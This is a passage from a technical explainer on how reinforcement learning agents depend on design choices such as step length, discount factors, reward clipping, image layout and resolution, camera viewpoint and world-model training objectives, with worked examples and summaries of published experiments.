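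The repair that Tallec and colleagues proposed, deep advantage updating (DAU), learns V(s) and a separate function A(s, a), and combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + δt A(s, a)

A(s, a) corresponds to the expression in square brackets above. For the cart, it differs by 2 between the actions at any step length. Many pairs of V and A produce the same Q, so DAU fixes A at zero for the action the policy prefers. DAU also explores with noise that changes gradually, which keeps the agent pushing in one direction for a similar number of seconds at any step length. It makes the learning rate proportional to δt. The analysis shows that if the learning rate shrinks more slowly than δt, the network's weights can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short time, and if it shrinks faster, they stay at their initial values.

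Tallec and colleagues compared DAU with DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions, on four simulated control tasks. They also compared it with DQN on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The step length ranged from 2 to 50 milliseconds on some tasks and from 0.5 to 10 milliseconds on others. DAU performed reasonably at every step length on Pendulum, Bipedal Walker and Ant. With shorter steps, DDPG got worse on Ant and Half-Cheetah and became more variable on Pendulum.

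The results for DAU on Half-Cheetah also depended on the step length. Tallec and colleagues suggest that the simulated animal can settle into walking on its head or its back, which creates jumps in the value function. Noise made the results hard to interpret on Cartpole, the only task with discrete actions, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about DQN. Each result averages only five runs.

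DAU was not fully independent of the step length either. Every agent learned from a store of its last million transitions, which held about 14 hours of simulated experience at 50 milliseconds per step but only 33 minutes at 2 milliseconds. Tallec and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a memory network would also need adjusting to retain information for the same number of seconds.

### When the environment is random

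Dividing by δt restores the difference between actions, but it also magnifies noise. Suppose random knocks displace the cart with a variance of δt square metres per step, and the agent estimates the cart's average velocity from its displacement over single steps. The standard deviation of one estimate is about 3 metres per second with steps of a tenth of a second, and about 32 with steps of a millisecond. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 metres per second takes 1,000 samples in the first case and 100,000 in the second. Both amount to 100 seconds of experience, so short steps are a disadvantage here only if the number of samples is limited.

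*A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that learns from a fixed batch of recorded transitions. Shorter steps bring the batch closer to the continuous problem but can increase the statistical error, so they do not always produce a better policy. Instead of DAU's two functions, the method learns a single one, V(s) + A(s, a)/β, where β is the discount rate per second. The differences between actions in this function do not shrink as the steps get shorter.

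*Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) describes a further difficulty for agents that learn the whole distribution of possible returns rather than its average. The distributions for different actions also converge as steps get shorter, but in many random environments they converge more slowly than their averages. If steps become 100 times shorter, the difference between the averages shrinks by a factor of 100, while the distance between the distributions may shrink by a factor of only 10. Dividing by the step length δt therefore preserves the difference between the averages but makes the spread very large, while dividing by √δt preserves the spread but lets the difference between the averages shrink.

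Wiltzer and colleagues tested both options on simulated option trading, using ten random seeds and models of ten stocks. Dividing by √δt gave the best results at all but the two lowest decision frequencies, and was close to the best there. DAU, which had worked on deterministic control tasks, was less reliable in this noisy one, as were the other methods that estimated the advantage divided by δt. At 35 decisions per second, a standard distributional agent struggled to distinguish an action that ended the episode with a return of zero from a better alternative.

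Real systems may also act at irregular intervals. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) describes a method for estimating the advantage per unit of time when many short steps alternate with large jumps. In the reported experiments, the method outperformed earlier continuous-time methods and strong discrete-time algorithms on control benchmarks and a trading task.

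### The discount horizon

The discount factor also builds in an assumption about time. With a discount of 0.99 per decision, the agent's horizon, the period over which rewards have much influence, is about 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 decisions. At 15 decisions per second, that is about 6.7 seconds. A reward 60 seconds away is 900 decisions away, so its weight is 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.0001.

If a designer removes the frame skip without changing the discount factor, the agent makes 60 decisions per second and its horizon falls to 1.7 seconds.

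| Decisions per second | Discount per decision | Horizon | Weight of a reward 60 seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.99 | 6.7 seconds | 0.0001 |
| 60 | 0.99 | 1.7 seconds | 0.0000000000000002 |
| 60 | 0.9975 | 6.7 seconds | 0.0001 |

Changing the decision rate without adjusting the discount can reverse which policy is best. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1 after one second, another leads to a reward of 5 after five seconds, and the agent can use only one of them. With a discount of 0.99 per decision and 15 decisions per second, the discounted rewards are 0.86 and 2.35, so the agent should wait for the reward of 5. At 60 decisions per second, they are 0.55 and 0.25, so it should take the reward of 1. An experiment that varies the frame skip, like Castro's, therefore also varies the horizon unless the experimenter adjusts the discount.

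If a game contains only one reward, obtaining it is the best policy under any positive discount factor, however small the reward's weight. But estimation errors can easily hide a value of 0.0001, and even a small reward that comes sooner will outweigh it.

The usual correction raises the discount to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. Dividing the step by four changes 0.99 to 0.99^(1/4), or about 0.9975, as in the last row of the table. This keeps the horizon constant in seconds but brings the discount closer to 1, which weakens the standard guarantee that Q-learning converges, because that guarantee relies on each full round of updates multiplying the largest error by at most the discount. Halving the error takes up to 69 rounds at 0.99 and 276 at 0.9975. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) gives guarantees that do not weaken in this way, but only for environments that follow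 a particular kind of random continuous motion.

### Default settings at a different speed

Keeping the horizon constant is not always best in practice. Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, tested two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, with 4 to 64 milliseconds between actions. They kept the underlying simulation the same so that only the agent's timing changed. In the main task, Reacher, a simulated arm has to reach a target.

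For SAC on Reacher, the usual correction, which raises the discount for shorter steps and lowers it for longer ones, improved performance with long steps and reduced it with short ones. The default discount of 0.99 was already too high for this task, so raising it moved it further from the best value. With steps of 16 milliseconds, the best value was about 0.851, a horizon of only a tenth of a second. On a task of balancing a double pendulum, the best value was 0.9987, a horizon of about 12 seconds, and leaving the discount at 0.99 harmed performance with steps of 4 and 8 milliseconds. The correction can preserve a horizon that suits the task, but that horizon has to be found separately.

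With its default settings, PPO learned Reacher when steps were near the task's original 16.5 milliseconds but failed when they were 4 milliseconds. Farrahi and Mahmood suggest that each batch of experience contained too little information at the shorter step. A batch of 2,000 decisions covers 32 seconds, or about 13 episodes, with steps of 16 milliseconds, but only 8 seconds, or about three episodes, with steps of 4 milliseconds. The collapse of Q does not directly explain the failure, because PPO doesn't rank actions by comparing Q-values.

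They therefore made the batch size inversely proportional to the step length. They corrected the discount in the usual way only when lengthening the step, because doing so for shorter steps had also hurt PPO. With these changes, PPO learned at every speed they tested. On a real robot arm, the default settings performed significantly worse with 10-millisecond steps than with 40-millisecond steps, and the adjusted settings recovered the lost performance. That comparison used five runs of 100 minutes each.

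### Rewards of different sizes

Even with suitable timing, the agent may pursue the wrong goal if its designer changes the rewards. Clipping, for example, can turn a reward of 1,000 into 1. Suppose the left exit of a room leads to two coins worth 1 each, and the right exit leads to a chest worth 1,000. Ignoring discounting, an agent trained on clipped rewards values the left exit at 2 and the right exit at 1, so it learns to go left, and more training makes it do so more reliably.

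Clipping can also make a bad gamble look attractive. An action that wins 1 point with probability 0.6 and loses 100 with probability 0.4 loses 39.4 points on average. After clipping, it gains 0.2 on average.

Designers accept this distortion so that one learning rate can work for every game. PopArt, which Hessel and colleagues adopted, handles different reward sizes without changing the goal. It tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns and trains the network to predict a normalised value n. The agent then recovers the real value as μ + σn.

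Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the last layer of the network so that its predictions of real values stay the same. For example, if μ changes from 0 to 100 and σ from 1 to 50, a normalised output of 200 becomes 2. The real value is still 100 + 50 × 2 = 200.

### Treating a lost life as the end

Many Atari games give the player several lives. Some training pipelines treat the loss of one as the end of an episode, even though the game continues. The learning target at the end of an episode is the final reward alone, so these pipelines set the value of everything after a lost life to zero.

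Treating a lost life as the end of an episode gives the agent an immediate reason to avoid dying, even when the game deducts no points for it. If the agent expects to earn 10 more points by staying alive, losing a life appears to forfeit all 10. Without this rule, the agent would have to learn that losing a life is harmful from the lower scores that follow, possibly much later.

The rule fails when a life is worth sacrificing. Suppose an agent near the end of a timed game can collect 5 points by losing a spare life, and will earn another 10 points either way. The sacrifice is worth 15 points and playing safe is worth 10, but under the rule the sacrifice appears to be worth only 5. The rule can also encourage dying. If the agent expects to lose 5 points by continuing, dying looks better because the rule treats everything afterward as worth zero, even though the game will continue and deduct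 those points anyway.

### Testing adaptive replacements

Hessel and colleagues examined whether agents could learn these settings instead of using fixed values. They used A2C, an actor-critic algorithm that trains a policy directly and judges its actions using estimates of state values. They first tested each setting in a tiny environment where the agent could store a separate value for every state. They trained 20 copies of each agent for 5,000 steps.

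The test of discounting used a row of nine states. The agent started in the middle and received a penalty of 1 for each move left and a growing reward for each move right, with a bonus of 9 at the right end. Although the task was only a few moves long, fixed discounts between 0.5 and 0.9 worked better than lower or higher ones. The adaptive agent adjusted its discount using a **metagradient**, an estimate of how a small change to the discount would have affected performance on the next batch of experience. It started at 0.95, a poor value for this task, and learned to lower the discount until it performed as well as the best fixed setting.

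In the same row of states, ordinary A2C deteriorated quickly when every reward was multiplied by a constant that made it much larger or smaller. A2C with PopArt performed better across several orders of magnitude of reward scale.

The test of action repetition used a ring of eleven states in which the agent could move in one direction or stay still. Staying still in the last state earned 100. Because 11 is prime, an agent that repeats every action a fixed number of times, from 1 to 10, can eventually stop there, unlike the agent on the ring of twelve. With 10 repetitions, the agent arrives after one decision and 10 steps, but with 9 it needs six decisions and 54 steps. Performance therefore depended heavily on the fixed value. An agent that learned how many times to repeat each action quickly found a suitable number.

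Hessel and colleagues then combined the adaptive components in one agent and trained it on 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game. The agent could repeat an action up to six times. It also replaced the usual image processing with full-resolution colour images and an LSTM. For each component, they compared this agent with one that used the standard Atari setting instead. For every component except the image processing, they also compared it with an agent that used neither the adaptive component nor the standard setting. They judged the agents by median human-normalised score.

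| Component | Compared with the standard setting | Without either remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned action repetition | Almost as good as a fixed repetition of 4 | Acting on every frame kept pace for 100 million frames, then levelled off |
| Learned discount | Slightly better | No discounting performed very poorly |
| PopArt | Clearly worse than clipping | Raw rewards performed very poorly |
| Colour images and LSTM | Better than standard processing | Not applicable |

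A2C's early success when acting on every frame does not contradict the collapse of Q-learning, because A2C does not choose actions by comparing Q-values. Hessel and colleagues suspect that poorer exploration caused the later plateau. The image-processing comparison changed the resolution, colour, network and memory together, so it does not show which changes helped.

The adaptive component did clearly worse only when it replaced reward clipping. Hessel and colleagues infer that clipping does more than control the size of updates, and that in many Atari games how often an agent scores is a good guide to how well it plays. Although clipping did better on the median game, PopArt scored much higher on several games, including Centipede, where the agent with clipped rewards got stuck with a poor policy. Similarly, the agent without discounting did badly overall but beat some of the strongest agents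 of the time at Bowling.

The learned discounts also varied widely between games. The horizon rose to about 1,000 decisions or more in Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham, but fell during training in Surround and Double Dunk.

### From Atari to other tasks

Hessel and colleagues tested how well the settings transferred by training the fully adaptive agent and an agent with all the standard Atari settings on 28 simulated control tasks, without further tuning. They removed the convolutional layers, because the observations were not images, and changed the output to suit continuous actions. The adaptive agent performed much better on average and was rarely worse. On average, it also outperformed a related agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, although the tuned agent did better on a few.

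This is good evidence that the Atari settings as a group suit Atari better than other environments, but it does not show which setting was responsible. Clipping cannot have distorted the goal, because the rewards in these tasks already lay between 0 and 1. In all but one task, the agent could recover the full state from its observation, so memory should have mattered little. The fixed discount and fixed action repeats are more likely causes, though PopArt may also have helped by normalising the returns.

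Adaptive components have their own settings. Hessel and colleagues still had to choose learning rates for the network, the metagradient and PopArt, as well as the maximum number of times an action could be repeated. In *TARC* (2025), robots learned how long to repeat each action and received a small penalty for every new decision. The size of the penalty made little difference to a remote-controlled car. A four-legged robot made no fewer decisions when the penalty was 0.001 or less, and its reward collapsed at 0.05 or more. Between 0.001 and 0.005, it made decisions much less often without losing reward.

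Algorithms that work on many tasks with one fixed configuration only partly weaken the criticism. Farrahi and Mahmood note that researchers have used roughly the same default values for PPO and SAC on many simulated benchmarks with good results, so a new task does not always need extensive tuning. But the benchmarks' designers had already chosen a suitable step length for each, and PPO's defaults failed when Farrahi and Mahmood changed it. For SAC, the best horizons on two simple tasks differed by a factor of more than 100. A single configuration that succeeds because it normalises returns or adjusts its own horizon supports the case for adaptive settings. To show that fixed values are enough, an experiment would have to keep them unchanged while running the same environments at several speeds and reward scales.

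## Spatial layout: scrambled pixels, lost detail and fixed viewpoints

An agent that learns from images also depends on their layout. Its convolutional layers work well only if nearby pixels are related. Shrinking the image or showing the whole map from a fixed viewpoint adds further assumptions.

### How a convolutional layer works

A filter is a small grid of weights. The layer places it over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products and a constant. If the total is negative, the layer replaces it with zero. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights.

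For example, a filter with weights −1 and +1 can slide along a row of six pixels with values 0, 0, 9, 9, 0, 0. If negative results are set to zero, the outputs are 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, where the 9 marks the left edge of the bright object. When the object moves one pixel to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, so the same weights detect the edge in its new place.

DQN's first filters move four pixels at a time, so when an object moves, their output is an exact shifted copy only if the distance is a multiple of four pixels. Each of the 16 filters is applied at 20 positions across and 20 down, giving 6,400 outputs in total. The second layer filters this grid, and each of its outputs depends on a region of 20×20 pixels. The fully connected layer after that is the first to combine information from the whole screen.

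Applying the same filters across the image reduces the experience an agent needs, because each filter learns from every position. If a ball passes through a hundred places during a game, all hundred appearances train the same filter, whereas a fully connected network has separate weights for each place.

### Scrambling the pixels

Suppose an experimenter rearranges the 7,056 pixels in the same random way in every image the agent receives. A person could no longer play the game, but the learning problem would be exactly as hard as before for a fully connected network.

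To see why, write the image as a list of pixel values x. The first layer of a fully connected network computes Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. The scrambled image is Px, where P is the matrix that rearranges the pixels. A network with the weights WPᵀ then computes

WPᵀPx + b = Wx + b

because PᵀP leaves the list unchanged. For every network that plays the ordinary game, there is therefore another that plays the scrambled game identically, with the same weights attached to different pixels.

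If the two networks start with matching weights, their weights also match after every update, because the update to a weight depends on the value of its pixel and the error at the unit it feeds, not on where the pixel lies in the image. Designers normally draw the starting weights independently from the same distribution, so a rearranged set is as likely as the original. Over many training runs, the agent's returns on the two games will therefore have the same distribution, though they may be poor on both.

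The argument holds only if the experimenter scrambles the image after shrinking it. If the scrambling came first, each pixel of the smaller image would blend several unrelated pixels, which would destroy information for any network.

A convolutional network has no such equivalence, because each filter combines only the pixels within an 8×8 patch. After scrambling, two pixels that were neighbours can share a patch only if they land within seven rows and seven columns of each other. Once the first pixel has been placed, 7,055 places remain for the second. Ignoring the edges of the image, 15 × 15 − 1 = 224 of them are close enough, so the chance is 224/7,055, or about 3 per cent. The filters move four pixels at a time, so some of these pairs still never share a patch, which lowers the chance of sharing one to about 2 per cent.

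Scrambling also makes repeated filters less useful. In the ordinary game, a ball is the same small square wherever it goes. After scrambling, the ball becomes a few scattered dots, which appear in entirely different places once it moves by its own width. A filter that has learned to detect one arrangement does little to detect the next.

The fully connected layer at the end can still combine information from distant parts of the screen, so the network need not fail completely. But the earlier layers have already reduced 28,224 pixel values to 2,592 outputs. This reduction loses little useful information in an ordinary image, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar, but it may discard something the agent needs in a scrambled image, where they are unrelated.

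### How much scrambling harms image classifiers

The clearest measurements come from image classification. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, applied one fixed permutation to the pixels of all the training and test images in each of three collections. Ivan then trained a convolutional network, and a fully connected network made of its last layers, on both the ordinary and the scrambled images. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly. Each collection has ten categories, so guessing would score about 10 per cent.

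| Images | Convolutional, ordinary | Convolutional, scrambled | Fully connected, ordinary | Fully connected, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR10 (colour photographs) | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

As the argument implies, scrambling made almost no difference to the fully connected network. The convolutional network lost its advantage on all three collections and did slightly worse than the fully connected one. Its performance dropped a little on digits and a lot on photographs. Objects in the photographs are not centred, so a network benefits greatly from recognising the same pattern in different places. The digits vary less in position, and their individual pixels are more informative.

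Ivan also cut the photographs into square tiles and shuffled only the tiles. Accuracy fell considerably even with four tiles per side, when each tile was an intact 8×8 patch. In another test, Ivan used filters with gaps between their weights, so that each covered a wider area. These raised accuracy on the scrambled photographs to 62 per cent because they captured some of the relations that scrambling had spread across the image.

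Unlike a fixed permutation, a new random permutation for each image would preserve only the number of pixels of each brightness. In Pong, these counts hardly change as the ball crosses the screen, so no network could learn from them where to move, however long it trained.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained networks on 10,000 images of digits with shuffled pixels. When the training and test images had the same permutation, a fully connected network's error stayed at about 3 per cent, while that of ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, rose from 1.4–2.5 per cent to 4.1–6.0 per cent. When the permutations for training and test images were drawn independently, the error rose to about 49 per cent for the fully connected network and 45 per cent for ResNet-50, which is close to guessing on their version of the task. They do not specify whether each image had its own permutation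 or each set had one. In either case, what the network had learned about a particular pixel no longer held in the test.

None of these results come from reinforcement learning. Scrambling might impair an agent more, because an agent that learns slowly also collects worse experience. The effect might be smaller in games with simple screens and fixed layouts, which resemble the digits more than the photographs. Training convolutional and fully connected agents on ordinary and scrambled versions of the same games would test this directly.

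### Networks that ignore the order of their inputs

A network can learn one fixed arrangement of inputs, but its policy will usually fail if the arrangement changes later. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) report that a fully connected policy with only five inputs scored 593 on average at balancing a pole on a cart, but only 38 when they shuffled the inputs. They designed a layer, AttentionNeuron, whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs, and tested it on several tasks, including Pong.

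For Pong, they divided each stack of four 84×84 images into 196 patches of 6×6 pixels and shuffled the patches. The layer applies the same two functions to every patch. One produces a value from the patch's pixels, and the other produces a key from the agent's previous action and the changes between consecutive images.

The layer also has 400 fixed lists of numbers called queries. It compares each query with all the keys to give every patch a weight, and the weights for one query add up to 1. The output for query i is the weighted average

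mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is the value of patch j and wᵢⱼ its weight. With three patches that have values of 10, 20 and 30 and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 14. If the patches change places, each weight moves with its value, so the average is still 14.

Tang and Ha arranged the 400 outputs in a 20×20 grid and passed them to a convolutional network, which worked better here than a fully connected one. Their agent therefore still relied on filters, but applied them to a grid that the layer had learned to fill rather than to the shuffled screen.

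Tang and Ha recorded 1,000 games of Pong played by an agent they had already trained with PPO, then trained a new network to reproduce that agent's outputs rather than to learn from reward. The new network consistently scored 21, the maximum, even with shuffled patches. The PPO agent's own network could not handle shuffled screens, so the experiment does not show that an agent could learn to play on them by trial and error. The pixels within each patch also stayed in order, and the method failed when Tang and Ha used single pixels as inputs instead of patches.

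They also reshuffled the inputs at regular intervals during an episode, which the agents had not been trained for. CarRacing is a driving game played from images, and in Ant a simulated four-legged robot walks using 28 sensor readings.

| Steps between shuffles | Pong | CarRacing | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −20 | 732 | 2,053 |
| 100 | −10 | 768 | 2,406 |
| 500 | 18 | 805 | 2,548 |
| No reshuffling | 21 | 801 | 2,576 |

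Reshuffling mattered even though the layer ignores order, probably because the layer compares consecutive images of the same patch. Just after a reshuffle, one input may combine earlier images of one patch with the current image of another. That would explain a brief disturbance, but not why reshuffling hurt the Pong agent so much more than the CarRacing agent. The Pong agent was the only one of the three in the table that had learned by imitation. A network that has only copied successful games gets little practice at recovering from mistakes, so it may lose the point after a brief disturbance.

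Ignoring the order of patches also discards information. Suppose that at two moments in Pong the paddles are in the same positions and the ball is moving along the same path, but exactly six pixels lower at the second moment. Against the plain background, the set of patches is the same both times, so the layer must give the same output and the agent cannot tell the two heights apart. A perfect score against Pong's predictable built-in opponent does not prove that the agent reconstructed the screen.

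The other drawbacks are easier to measure. On the pole-balancing task, Tang and Ha's agent scored 472, compared with 593 for the fully connected policy with its inputs in order, partly because it needed time in each episode to work out which input was which. On CarRacing it scored 801, compared with 901 for an earlier agent that could not handle shuffling. Imitation on Ant also required a larger network, which averaged 2,579, while a small one averaged 2,034 with very uneven results. Smaller patches also increase computation. With single pixels, each of the 400 queries would be compared with 7,056 keys instead of 196, 36 times as many.

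Losing exact layout can have benefits. When Tang and Ha replaced the grass in CarRacing with four unfamiliar backgrounds, their agent scored between 171 and 661, while the earlier agent scored below zero on all of them. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, disrupted layout more mildly by randomly swapping neighbouring positions in the output of the last convolutional layer during training, but not during testing. They report that their agent played unseen levels of Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, better than agents trained with other methods for preventing memorisation. This suggests that ordinary agents can rely too much on exactly where features appear.

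### Detail lost when the image shrinks

Unlike shuffling pixels, shrinking an image loses detail. Reducing an Atari screen from 210×160 to 84×84 replaces about 4.8 original pixels with each new one. How a small object appears afterward depends on the resizing method.

One method shrinks the image by averaging the pixels that each new pixel covers. A single white pixel on a black background, with a brightness of 255, then becomes a grey pixel of about 54, or several fainter ones if it falls on a boundary between new pixels. If the original pixel was only two levels brighter than its background, averaging reduces the difference to less than half a level, and rounding erases it.

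Averaging can also merge objects. Two adjacent one-pixel missiles, each with a brightness of 100, produce the same average as a single one-pixel missile with a brightness of 200 if they fall within the same new pixel. An agent that needs to dodge differently in the two cases cannot tell them apart. A black gap one row high between two white platforms covers only 40 per cent of a new row, so it appears light grey, with a brightness of 153, instead of black. If the gap is split between two new rows, it contrasts even less with the platforms.

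A faster method keeps two of every five rows of pixels, for instance the first and third, and drops the rest. An object one row high is then visible in only two of every five vertical positions, so it flickers as it falls. An object two rows high disappears in one position out of five, and an object three rows high is always at least partly visible. Frame skipping can hide brief events in a similar way, but here the agent's failures depend on where an object is rather than when it appears.

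A larger image avoids this loss of detail but needs more computation. At full resolution, the filters would have the same number of weights, but the first layer would apply them at nearly five times as many positions. Even an object that remains visible after the image is shrunk may have little influence on what the network learns if it counts for too little in the training objective.

### Fixed and agent-centred views

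In a game that shows the whole map, the player's avatar may occupy only a few pixels of the reduced image. The agent has to find those pixels before it can tell whether a key is to the avatar's left or right. Convolutional filters can detect the avatar and the key anywhere on the screen, but the fully connected layer that follows has separate weights for each position, so it may have to relearn the relation between them in every part of the map.

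On an empty map of 10×10 squares, there are 39,600 ways to place a key and an avatar that can face four directions. If the map moves so that the avatar always stays in the centre, only the key's relative position and the avatar's direction matter, which leaves 1,440 arrangements. If the map also rotates so that the avatar always faces up, 360 are left.

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, tested whether such changes help agents on new levels. They used A2C with three convolutional layers and 84×84 images. They compared the fixed view with five combinations of centring, rotating and cropping to the avatar's surroundings. For each combination and game, they trained three agents for 200 to 400 million frames, then played every level 20 times.

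In Zelda, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies. In Boulderdash, it collects ten diamonds while boulders fall, and in Solarfox it steers a constantly moving ship towards diamonds without hitting bullets or the edges of the map. The agents trained on five levels of each game, and Ye and colleagues tested them on 45 or 50 others. Simple Zelda has no walls or enemies, and its key and door were always to the left of the starting position in the 1,190 training levels and always to the right in the test levels. The table gives the percentage of games the agents won on unseen levels.

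| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulderdash | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| Rotated | 70.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 86.1 |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 90.7 |
| Centred, rotated and cropped | 62.9 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 86.4 |

Ye and colleagues claim that deep reinforcement learning with a fixed view of the whole map does not generally produce policies that work on new levels. Their results for Solarfox contradict the strong form of this claim. Agents with a fixed view won 88 per cent of games on the training levels and 49 per cent on new ones, so they retained much of what they had learned. Centring the view raised the win rate on new levels to 86 per cent, which is good evidence that the view matters in that game.

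An agent-centred view was also not enough for agents to generalise well. In Zelda, the best combination won only 22 per cent of games on new levels, compared with 66 per cent on the training levels. The Boulderdash results are weak evidence either way, because no combination won more than 30 per cent of games even in training. Ye and colleagues suggest that the agents could not tell how many diamonds they had collected, which is a problem of memory rather than viewpoint.

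Another explanation for the Simple Zelda result is that rotation made training more varied, as well as changing the agent's perspective. With a fixed view, moving left earned the reward in every training level, so training did not favour a policy that looked for the key. With rotation, the map turned according to the avatar's random starting direction, so the key could appear on any side of the screen. In early trials, agents with a rotated, centred and cropped view still learned to "go left" by using the avatar's picture to work out which way the map had turned. Ye and colleagues then replaced the avatar with a plain square, which improved results on new levels.

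Cropping also changes the amount of detail. If a map 13 squares wide fills an 84-pixel image, each square is about six pixels wide. A centred view needs room for up to 12 squares on either side of the avatar, which shrinks each square to about three pixels. In a crop five squares wide, each square gets about 17 pixels. Some of the benefit of cropping may therefore come from showing nearby objects at a larger size. But the agent no longer sees the rest of the map, which would matter in a game where it had to find a distant enemy in time.

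The experiment shows only that, with five training levels and a small network, a fixed view can make it much harder to learn a policy that works on other levels. How much harder depends on the game. Ye and colleagues cite evidence from other researchers that larger networks generalise better, but did not test whether a larger network would do as well with a fixed view as with a centred one. Centring the view also requires the avatar's location, which they took from the game engine. A moving camera raises related problems for robots.

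### What people assume when they play

People handle a fixed view of a map easily, but they bring assumptions of their own. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much players depend on such assumptions in a platform game where they had to take a key to a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. The researchers redrew the game in several ways without changing its rules or shortest solution, and recruited 120 people to play each version without telling them the goal.

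They also tested a learning agent that received extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. The full game was too hard for it, so they made similar changes to a smaller game. The table compares each version with the original.

| Change to the game | What it hides | Average time for people | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.8 minutes | – |
| Objects become plain blocks | What each object is for | 4.3 minutes | No significant change |
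| Textures fill the empty space | Where it is possible to walk or climb | 4.7 minutes | No significant change |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | Which things behave alike | 7.6 minutes | Nearly twice as many steps |
| Plain blocks, with decoys everywhere | Which places contain objects | 7.7 minutes | No significant change |
| All of these at once | All of the above | 20 minutes | Not reported |

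The 20-minute average may understate the difficulty of the last version. So many people gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment, and many who finished said they had done so only by memorising the game.

The agent slowed down only in the version of the game where similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues plausibly attribute this to its convolutional network. Neighbouring pixels still belonged together, but a filter that learned to detect one platform would not detect the others. They had no fully connected agent for comparison, so they could not rule out that the more varied textures made the game harder for any network. The agent's results are also averages over five successful training runs, so they do not show whether some changes made failure more common. With so few runs, a moderate slowdown could go unnoticed.

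The sizes of the human and agent effects are not directly comparable, because the games differed. In one earlier test, however, Dubey and colleagues gave people and the agent the same small game, with ordinary and unfamiliar graphics. People needed about 3,000 actions with the ordinary graphics and 6,500 with the unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. Even with the unfamiliar graphics, people learned the game with roughly 600 times fewer actions than the agent.

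The human players brought a lifetime of experience to the game, so changing the graphics broke assumptions they had learned elsewhere. The agent trained from scratch on each version, so it had no earlier expectations about keys, ladders or spikes. Its assumptions about images came from its design. A game can therefore be unusual for a person but not for an agent, or the reverse.

Dubey and colleagues also built a game in which human assumptions lowered the score. It showed a robot and a princess, with more rewards hidden in space that looked empty. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

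## Irrelevant detail, small objects and unpredictable noise

Many agents learn from prediction as well as reward. Rewards may be rare, but an agent can compare every new image with its prediction. Training on that comparison assumes that whatever fills the image, or is hard to predict, matters to the task. In Pong, however, the ball determines every point but covers only a tiny part of the screen. A video playing behind the game would cover most of the screen without affecting the score.

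### How a world model learns

A **world model** is a network that predicts the observation and reward that will follow each of the agent's actions. The agent can train its policy on sequences predicted by this network, so it needs less experience of the real environment.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, describe the design of DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this kind. A recurrent state h summarises the past. When a 64×64 image arrives, an encoder combines it with h to produce z, a code for the present moment. A second network guesses z from h alone, and its guesses take the place of real images when the model imagines the future. Other networks use h and z to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue. Training minimises

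image error + reward error + continuation error + β KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the distribution of z given the image, p is the distribution guessed without it, β is a fixed weight and KL measures how far q differs from p. This last term penalises the model for storing anything it could not have predicted, such as a random background. The model will still store the background if doing so reduces the image error by more than it adds to the penalty.

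### What a missing ball costs

A white ball of four pixels on a black background takes up about 0.1 per cent of a 64×64 image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a model that leaves out the ball adds 4 to the squared error, summed over the image. An error of 0.03 at every pixel, or about 8 levels of brightness out of 255, adds almost as much.

When the background moves, the ball accounts for an even smaller share of the error. If the brightness of each background pixel varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, a model that always predicts the average has a total squared error of about 164. Explaining 2.4 per cent of that variation reduces the error as much as drawing the ball perfectly.

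When a model is uncertain about the ball's position, leaving the ball out can give a lower error than guessing where it is. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be in any of ten separate places. If the model draws it in one of them, the expected error is 7.2, because nine guesses in ten are wrong and each wrong guess adds 4 for the ball it drew and 4 for the ball it missed. Leaving the ball out gives an error of 4. The lowest expected error, 3.6, comes from drawing a barely visible ball, at one tenth the brightness, in all ten places. A model that samples one possible future instead of predicting an average can avoid these faint copies, but a missing ball still adds little to its image error.

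The reward error helps the model learn to represent the ball, because the ball's position predicts who will score. But most frames of Pong contain no reward, so this signal is weak. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) calls the general problem objective mismatch and notes that a model that is more accurate overall can produce a worse policy than a less accurate model focused on the task.

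### Models that lose small objects

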